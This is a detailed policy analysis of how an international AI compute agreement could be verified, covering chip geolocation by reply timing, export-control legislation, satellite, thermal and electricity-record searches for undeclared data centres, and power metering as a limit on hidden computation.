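Export controls would be easier to enforce if chips could report their location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers at known places around the world send messages to a chip and time its replies. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number that it alone should hold. No signal travels faster than light, so a correctly signed reply within one millisecond shows that the key is at most 150 kilometres from the server. In practice the key must be nearer, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum and the chip needs time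 to answer. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. The verifier can use several servers to narrow the area where the chip could be.

This establishes only the location of the key. If someone extracted the key from the chip, another device could answer in its place, and Scher and Thiergart regard this as the method's main security problem. They think remote location checks probably require better protection against tampering than chips had when they wrote in 2024. They propose building the function into new chips or adding a second processor beside existing ones. A chip without power cannot reply, so the verifier would also need a rule for chips that don't reply, which could be broken, in storage or stolen.

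Locating chips by timing their replies is better suited to export controls than to an arms agreement. To enforce a ban on exports to China, an official needs to know which country a chip is in, and an error of 100 kilometres seldom matters. Under an agreement that includes China, Chinese chips are supposed to be in China, and the verifier needs to know whether they are in the declared building. Moving a chip 20 kilometres across a city delays the reply by about a fifth of a millisecond, which is easy to mistake for ordinary network delay. Timing could show that chips had left a country, but inspectors or cameras would still have to confirm that they were in the declared building.

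### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. It was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

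That need not mean a signal from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, and gives it up to a year to impose one. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, since an operator who knows the date can prepare. However, "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, and the department could require them in its rules.

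Industry and legislators have disagreed about whether location signals are ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

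Nvidia publicly went further on 30 November. Eastland reports that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program, which can show American auditors where the chips are. The requirement targets a part of the market where tracking is weak. Epoch AI found that most smuggled chips seem to pass through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. But the requirement would not cover a server that an assembler diverted before any neocloud received it. The software also may not work against a state that controls the machines it runs on, even if it works for cooperative customers.

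Neither measure would give an international verifier much useful information as it stands. The committee's version of the act covers chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. It leaves out chips inside the United States, where Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up. The data from Nvidia's software would go to American auditors. China would presumably want the same information about American chips, from a system that its own engineers could examine.

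### Chips made in China

American tracking also leaves out the chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Much of Huawei's production so far has depended on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. An inventory of finished chips alone would have missed this stockpile, so the verifier would need to count loose dies and memory too.

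Huawei's largest sites are small by American standards. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for the computing equipment, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. These figures rest on satellite images, company disclosures and assumptions about how full the racks are. Horinger provides a little over half as much computing per megawatt as the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, so a hidden cluster of Huawei chips would need more power and cooling than a cluster of Nvidia chips with the same computing capacity.

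Huawei makes a small share of the world's AI chips, but its 2026 production could still supply 880 clusters, each able to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Epoch AI's estimate of that production ranges as high as 6% of Nvidia's, so it could be off by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. To reduce this error, inspectors would need access to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and to memory makers such as CXMT. The Chinese supply chain is also concentrated, so the same comparison of records should work there if Beijing allows it.

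China would have the same worry about the United States, on a larger scale. About 10% of the world's AI compute is in China, including chips made there. If the United States had 72% of the stock at the end of 2025, a 1% error in counting its share would be about 160,000 H100-equivalents, twice the capacity of Horinger.

### Could a state build a secret chip plant?

Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert plant could not produce frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. Huawei's difficulties support this view. Huawei works openly with SMIC, China's best chip manufacturer, but it cannot get enough memory, and SMIC's leading process fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines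 before 2030. A secret plant would face the same shortages and would also have to hide its purchases.

As compute thresholds fall, fewer and less advanced chips are enough for a violation, so a covert chip plant becomes more plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a plant would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so hidden data centres would cause verification to fail first. They suggest tracking chip-making equipment as an additional safeguard. According to Eastland, the Match Act, another measure attached to the American defence bill, would require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines. Their applications for permission could help to locate the machines.

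Undeclared production at a known plant seems a more realistic danger than a secret plant. Every chip factory discards defective dies, and outsiders do not know exactly how many. If Huawei's suppliers concealed one percent of its 2026 output, the missing 15,000 chips would equal about 8,800 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three days. Memory and packaging records would make the missing chips harder to hide, but a one percent shortfall could easily pass for ordinary waste unless inspectors also counted the scrap.

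## Searching for undeclared data centres

Chips missing from the inventory turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a verifier can look for buildings with an unusually large power supply and an unusual amount of cooling. The search matters most when an agreement begins, because nobody can trace the owners of perhaps a million existing chips. Success depends mainly on the size of the site. Analysts can usually recognise a large, undisguised data centre in satellite images, but no public evidence shows that they can reliably find a site with 1,000 H100s, which could break the strictest proposed ban in a month.

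### What is visible from above

Three features together distinguish modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's public catalogue of large sites. Cooling units, usually boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States, the substation is normally an open yard of transformers and cables, while in China a building often covers it.

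Construction is easier to see than operation. Clearing land, laying foundations and putting up the steel and roof takes many months, and anyone can follow the work in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have a resolution of ten metres. Analysts can also search archived images to see when a building went up, which would help with sites older than the agreement. They need a resolution of about 30 centimetres to identify cooling equipment and count its fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices for commercial images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one set of images covering all of China would cost over $140 million. A government could afford that, but analysts would still have to interpret the images.

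Public researchers avoid this problem by starting from a lead. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Its analysts knew the county, so they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported is older and counts chips, not computing capacity. Most of the catalogued sites are in the United States, where companies publicise their projects and local authorities put permits online. Epoch AI also concentrates on the largest sites and warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of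 compute.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Once analysts have located a site, they can estimate how much power it was built to use. Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling, then counts the cooling units and their fans and measures their size. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it worked out how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. It multiplies this by the number of units, then divides by an overhead factor to get the power of the computing equipment alone, because the cooling also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the peak power of the whole site, Epoch AI multiplies that figure by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others.

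One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists how much water the towers can handle, which implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a different estimate, such as one based on the number of chips. The model may be less accurate on new sites, because Epoch AI used the same reference data to adjust it after finding larger errors. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that 80% of the model's results fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would probably be between 70 and 140 megawatts. Product specifications would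 allow errors up to a factor of two.

Analysts make much larger errors if they misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

Amazon's standard data centre design is a more serious problem for a search because it has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. For now, an analyst who relies on spotting outdoor cooling equipment could miss a large AI data centre even if nobody was trying to hide it.

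### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two known sites. One is a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna is building at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirms this. It announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows bare ground where part of the foundation was missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026. A verifier could check a state's declared construction plans in the same way.

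The second site is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. It later received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. Overhead images exposed the violation and later helped to check that xAI had corrected it.

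Power estimates for Memphis were less exact. The analyst inferred that a new substation would supply about 150 megawatts because it was the same size as another substation with that planned capacity, and the local utility's announcements supported this. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole site ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300.

The analyst knew both addresses in advance, so the case studies provide little evidence about finding an unknown site. An archived image of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows only two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which could have been the start of almost any construction project. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because even very large ones may look too generic.

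### What thermal satellites add

Thermal satellites measure infrared radiation, so they can show that a building is in use even when nothing outside it moves. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range day and night, because the chips and their cooling run constantly.

Thermal images from older satellites are too coarse to search for undeclared data centres. Landsat 8's thermal pixels are 100 metres across, and a building for 10,000 H100s would cover only about a fifth of one. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, so the same building would cover about 160 of its pixels. SatVu advertises in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images can show when a data centre starts operating. The Federation of American Scientists thinks heat from roofs, chillers and substations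 could be visible at this resolution, but it leaves testing this to future research.

Thermal images could help an inspector decide which of several suspicious buildings to visit first, for example by showing that a supposedly empty warehouse gives off megawatts of heat at night. But heat from AI chips is no different from that of ordinary servers, a Bitcoin mine or an industrial process, and clouds block the view.

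### How detection gets harder as sites shrink

The only measured detection rate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the four was a university cluster.

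This evidence only weakly supports a detection limit of 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the sample. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a program that detected half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that more effort or secret methods might reveal smaller sites.

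The false-alarm rate is also missing. Without it, a perfect detection rate means little, because a program can find every data centre by flagging every building. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms.

Koopmanschap and Barten also worked out what a site would look like at different sizes. The table's power figure for 100,000 chips is from Scher and Thiergart, and the other three are Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder estimates. The times assume 40% utilisation, as before.

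| H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Typical cooling | Sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | The largest data centres, Bitcoin mines and industrial plants |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus factories and large campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
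| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial buildings in the US alone |

The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The range for sites above 10 megawatts is probably too low because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese facilities.

The best clue to an undeclared data centre with 10,000 H100s is a cooling tower at a building that would usually be too small to have one. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Searching for small buildings with cooling towers would still produce 30,000 candidates for every million smaller buildings, so analysts also have to distinguish the tall, ground-mounted towers of a data centre from the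 small rooftop units on other buildings.

At 1,000 H100s the mismatch disappears, because manufacturers' standard one-megawatt designs use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and mid-size offices. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container with cooling equipment that looks like ordinary air conditioning. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but these also show only the outside, and a state can bar the aircraft and drones from its airspace.

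Whether satellites are good enough depends on the limit the parties choose. Violating the loosest proposed ban would require a very large site. Under the strictest ban, the verifier would have to find one-megawatt sites, a size at which Clymer's program failed.

These figures are for H100s, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole Omaha site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At the projected 2028 efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 4.4 megawatts, less than half the level at which Clymer's program worked.

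Distributed training would also let a violator use smaller sites. If 100,000 H100s were spread over twenty sites, each would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think this is too little power to reveal a site, and they expect that a state that already had the chips could hide clusters of this size.

### Searching electricity records

A data centre uses a lot of electricity at an almost constant rate, while demand in most commercial buildings rises in the morning and falls at night. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares the consumption of a one-gigawatt site to that of about a million American homes. The utility supplying such a site will know about it. An investigator with access to billing records could list all customers with a high, flat load and remove those whose load has a known explanation.

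Many sites other than data centres draw power around the clock, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, the largest of them at 500 megawatts. A search for sites using around one megawatt would also pick up large hospitals, cold stores, supermarkets and telephone exchanges.

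Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining electricity records with satellite images because they consider the two independent. A building that looks ordinary may have an unusual load, or the reverse. Combining them would shorten the list of candidate sites, but perhaps by less than they expect, because some other buildings would match in both sources. A cold store has a flat load and a lot of cooling equipment, and so does a data centre that runs no AI.

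Registration would make the remaining names easier to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that every data centre using more than one megawatt might have to register, whether or not it contains AI chips. Investigators could then concentrate on unregistered customers with suspicious loads. But thousands or tens of thousands of data centres would have to register, and some run classified government networks that no state will readily open to inspectors.

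The records are also held by the state under inspection or by companies it regulates. A government trying to catch a private firm can order utilities to provide them, but one running its own secret site can withhold or alter them. Foreign inspectors would therefore need the right to obtain the records directly from utilities and a way to check them, such as comparing customers' bills with power station output.

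Private generation weakens the method further, because a site with its own power supply doesn't appear in the utility's accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider private generation fairly easy at any scale, and note that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make it normal. It can make a site more visible in other ways. The turbines in Memphis were easy to see from the air, and gas turbines need a steady supply of fuel. But Scher and Thiergart point out that states already have compact power plants that attract no special attention. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing between tens and the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

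### When a state tries to hide a site

All these estimates are for sites that nobody has deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the larger size to be difficult to hide. They call this the least certain part of their analysis. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues recommend satellite images, supplier records and inspections of suspect buildings, but concede that it would be difficult to find a well-hidden site this way if its operators kept it secret.

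Overhead imagery would not reveal some hiding places. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) raises the possibility of undeclared chips in a separate room of a declared data centre, or of chips in use at a site declared as a warehouse for them. In the first case, a satellite image would show only the declared data centre, so inspectors would have to walk through the building and compare it with its plans.

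Satellite images would show little of an underground data centre after construction. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors might detect one, but only from nearby, so they could be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have methods of detecting underground construction. Those methods alone cannot distinguish a data centre from a mine or a bunker.

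A less conventional hiding place is the seabed, where companies have already operated small data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents there. Power and cooling would not prevent this, because the cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, well within the capacity of existing submarine power cables, and the sea would carry away the heat. Existing underwater facilities are far smaller. One near Shanghai, which is not fully submerged, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

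Repairs would be the main obstacle to training a large model in a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often have to fix such faults by hand, for example by cleaning an optical fibre or reseating a connector, which they could not do inside the capsule. The operator would need many spare chips and connections, and would still lose a lot of time.

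A finished underwater site would be hard to detect. In most open coastal waters, its heat would be indistinguishable from natural changes in surface temperature. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres of the site, usually inside the other state's territorial waters, and analysts could easily mistake its hum for that of a wind farm or a pumping station. Construction would be much easier to detect. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables that such a site needs. Satellites can track these ships.

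For these reasons, Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. On land, technicians can reach the machines, and deliveries of equipment attract little attention. The comparison seems plausible, but they make it only briefly and analysed only the underwater option in detail. If it is correct, ruling out the seabed would not help the verifier much, because the more likely hiding places would remain.

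### People who know where the chips are

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, technicians and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart would add interviews by international inspectors and would track people with rare skills. They estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development or to chip design and manufacture. If several dozen of them left their jobs and stopped publishing in the same year, an intelligence agency would have reason to investigate.

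Whistleblowing also works less well for small sites, because they employ fewer people. If each person who knows the secret independently has a 1% chance per year of informing the verifier, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure, and it would probably be much lower in a state that punishes informants' families.

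Intelligence agencies can also track spending. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a one-megawatt site costs $38 million and a 10-megawatt site $380 million. The larger sum is hard to hide in a company's accounts, though not in a large defence budget. Koopmanschap and Barten consider intercepting communications less promising, because the heavy traffic between chips during training never leaves the building. Outsiders cannot judge from public information what agencies could achieve by combining all their sources, so the public evidence probably understates what the United States and China could find.

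A tip from an insider would be especially valuable because it can include an address, and satellite analysts are much better at examining a known building than at finding one in a whole country. They could look up when it was built, measure its cooling equipment and check whether it gives off heat at night. If the results matched the informant's account, the verifier would have a good reason to ask for an inspection.

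## Estimating from electricity use how much computing was done

Once inspectors know where a site is, they can meter its power supply. Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so the reading gives an upper limit on how much computing the site has done. This limit is loose, and for a 10-megawatt site running for a month, it is too high to rule out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An operator can also hide undeclared computing behind its declared work, and experiments on single chips suggest the hidden amount could be large.

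### From energy to operations

A site that draws 10 megawatts for 30 days uses 7.2 million kilowatt-hours, or 2.6 × 10¹³ joules. Only part of this energy reaches the AI chips, and the number of operations they get from each joule depends on the chip and the work. The relation is:

FLOP = (site energy ÷ overhead) × peak operations per joule × utilisation

The verifier can measure the site's energy use with its own meters if they cover every power supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could check the meter readings against the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

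Overhead is a site's total power divided by the power of its AI chips alone. It is the product of two ratios. The first, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, and it accounts for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI cites an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025 and 1.44 for a broader sample of large sites. The second is the power of the computing equipment divided by the power of the AI chips, and it accounts for everything else in the servers and networks. Epoch AI puts it at about 1.74 for a recent Nvidia system. Total overhead is therefore between 1.9 and 2.5, so the chips get roughly 40 to 53% of the electricity.

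The operator can measure its overhead precisely. For *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google separately recorded the power used by its AI chips, the power used by their supporting processors and memory, and the time its machines stood idle. An outsider has to estimate these figures or place meters closer to the chips. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole building, but measuring each chip precisely might require changing the design of every server.

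Peak operations per joule is a chip's maximum speed divided by its rated power. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros, which frontier training seldom uses. That is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, or twice as many with 8-bit numbers. These figures are public, but to use them the verifier needs to know which chips are installed and which number format they used. Inspectors can identify the chips, and the operator knows the format.

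Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the work achieves, is also known only to the operator. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

The actual amount of computing can be somewhat higher than this estimate. When a chip runs at a lower clock speed, its power falls faster than its speed, so it can do more operations per joule than the figure calculated from its data sheet. If the verifier knows how many chips there are, it can calculate a firmer upper limit by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of time.

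### A month at 10 megawatts

The table applies the formula to three generations of Nvidia chips, assuming they draw their full rated power all month. The GB300's speeds come from Nvidia, and its power rating of 1,400 watts comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. For Rubin, the newest generation, Nvidia publishes the speed of a complete 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips. The table uses a tenth of that speed, with the overhead already included in Nvidia's figure.

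| Chip and number format | Low: overhead 2.5, utilisation 1% | Typical training: overhead 2.44, utilisation 40% | High: overhead 1.9, utilisation 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.5 × 10²³ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| GB300, 16-bit | 1.9 × 10²³ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| GB300, 8-bit | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| GB300, 4-bit | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
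| Rubin, 16-bit | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |

The same meter reading is consistent with anything from 1.5 × 10²³ to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a more than two-thousandfold range. Utilisation contributes a factor of 90, the chip and number format together a factor of 19, and overhead only 1.3. Better estimates of cooling would therefore narrow this range much less than knowing which chips were used and how efficiently they ran.

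To rule out a violation, the verifier has to use the high column, because an operator hiding one has good reason to use electricity efficiently. Every value in that column exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if inspectors had confirmed that every chip was an H100 and that all work used 16-bit numbers, they could rule out a run of that size only if the average load stayed below about 5.7 megawatts. If they knew nothing about the chips, the load would have to stay below 0.3 megawatts.

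The 4-bit rows at 90% utilisation are probably unrealistic for training, since Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers. The conclusion holds without those rows, because Rubin chips using 8-bit numbers at typical utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days. Electricity metering works better for the loosest proposed ban, at 10²⁷ FLOP, because no chip in the table could do that much computing on 10 megawatts in a month.

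### Why a megawatt is not a fixed amount of compute

Google's data centre in Omaha shows how strongly computing capacity per megawatt depends on the choice of chip. Epoch AI estimates that each building there has or will have 79 megawatts for computing equipment. The first, which opened in April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the second, from later that year, holds 48,000. The third, which probably opened in June 2026, holds 111,000. Epoch AI expects 304,000 in a fourth building and 401,000 in a fifth, both in 2028. The site would then have 4.5 times today's computing capacity on 1.7 times the power.

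Epoch AI inferred which chips each building held mainly from when it opened and what Google was buying at the time. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with those expected in the fifth, the first building's computing capacity would rise tenfold without any change in its maximum power. A verifier relying on a meter and an old inventory would miss this, so inspectors would have to check the chips again after every upgrade.

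An average rate of improvement would not give reliable estimates for individual sites, because efficiency changes at different rates at each. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years, and its *AI energy use* still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. The projected gain from the first to the fifth building at Omaha is closer to 70% a year. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Epoch AI's projections imply a fall from about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt today to 400 in early 2028. By then, a megawatt at Omaha would support about four times as much computing as one at Horinger.

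### How much work can hide behind declared work

Usually a site has declared some permitted work, and the verifier wants to know how much undeclared work its chips could also have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on that extra work for a single chip and measures the quantities the limit depends on, using Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100.

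One analysis models a chip's power as the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, plus the power the chip draws even when not computing. It assumes, in the verifier's favour, that the meter is perfect and tamper-proof, and that the declared work really ran, which the verifier would have to confirm by other means. The operator controls everything else, including the number format, the data, the clock speed and the chip's idle state. These choices change the energy per operation. For example, a chip uses energy when bits switch between 0 and 1, so multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers.

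The verifier raises an alarm only if the chip used more energy than the declared work could honestly have needed. An operator whose declared work needs less can spend the difference on hidden work, as long as the chip also has time for it. The limit is the smaller of these two constraints:

β = min [ (h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP ÷ F) ÷ r_hidden , (1 − h) × γ ]

Here β is the hidden work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format, and h is the declared work as a share of the same total. The highest and lowest energy per declared operation are r_high and r_low, and the lowest energy per hidden operation is r_hidden. ΔP is the uncertainty in the overhead power, F is the chip's peak speed in the declared format, and γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden format.

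In the worst case, declared 16-bit work takes up 42% of the A100's capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. Each declared operation could need between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the declared work might draw between 144 and 287 watts. That leaves up to 143 watts for hidden work, and uncertainty about overhead adds another 41. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 184 watts is enough for about 361 trillion hidden 8-bit operations per second, which is 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit speed. The chip has time for them because it is free 58% of the time and runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Less declared work would reduce the energy available for hidden work, while more would reduce the time available.

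Kimpson and colleagues obtained the energy figures by running the same matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. Energy per operation varied 25-fold, from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly because of the number format. The narrower range in the worst case assumes that the verifier has confirmed the format of the declared work. To find how much energy hidden work uses, they added different amounts of it to a fixed task and measured the increase in energy.

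The limit of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every quantity takes the value most favourable to the operator at once. So the researchers also ran real schedules with hidden work and compared their energy use with that of honest runs. The largest hidden load that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, which supports their conclusion that power readings alone constrain hidden computing only weakly.

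More information lowers the limit. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows before it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy as the AI computation the researchers measured | 0.071 |
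| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed, which no outside verifier can currently observe. If the clock speed is unknown, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's hardware needs nearly the same energy as the operator's. The energy use of four A100s differed by no more than 2 to 3%, but the researchers did not compare different models, and a larger mismatch could raise the limit to 0.54.

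The third row assumes, fairly reasonably, that the operator wants the hidden computing to be useful. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing. When the researchers ran part of a real language model on real text, each operation needed at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much. Using that value in the formula without rerunning the declared work gives a limit of about 0.40. This may be a better guide to how much useful work an operator could hide today, although changes in clock speed could raise it. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other useful computations might need less energy than the two configurations they tested.

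They also give no formula for a whole site and read the energy from a sensor on the chip. An external meter would add uncertainty because it also records electrical losses and cooling. The 10-megawatt site could power about 7,500 H100s at the lowest overhead. If their limits applied there, a limit of 0.40 would allow nearly 8 × 10²⁴ hidden FLOP a month. A limit of 0.059 would allow 1.1 × 10²⁴, still slightly above the strictest proposed ban. At that lower limit, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take almost nine months.

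### What a meter can establish

Electricity readings give the strongest evidence when a site is supposed to be off. If the 10-megawatt site averaged less than 30 kilowatts for a month, even Rubin chips using 4-bit numbers at 90% utilisation could not have done 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would have to require operators to disconnect the chips, not just leave them idle. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, and by their formula, an operator who declared no work could still hide work equal to about a quarter of the chip's capacity.

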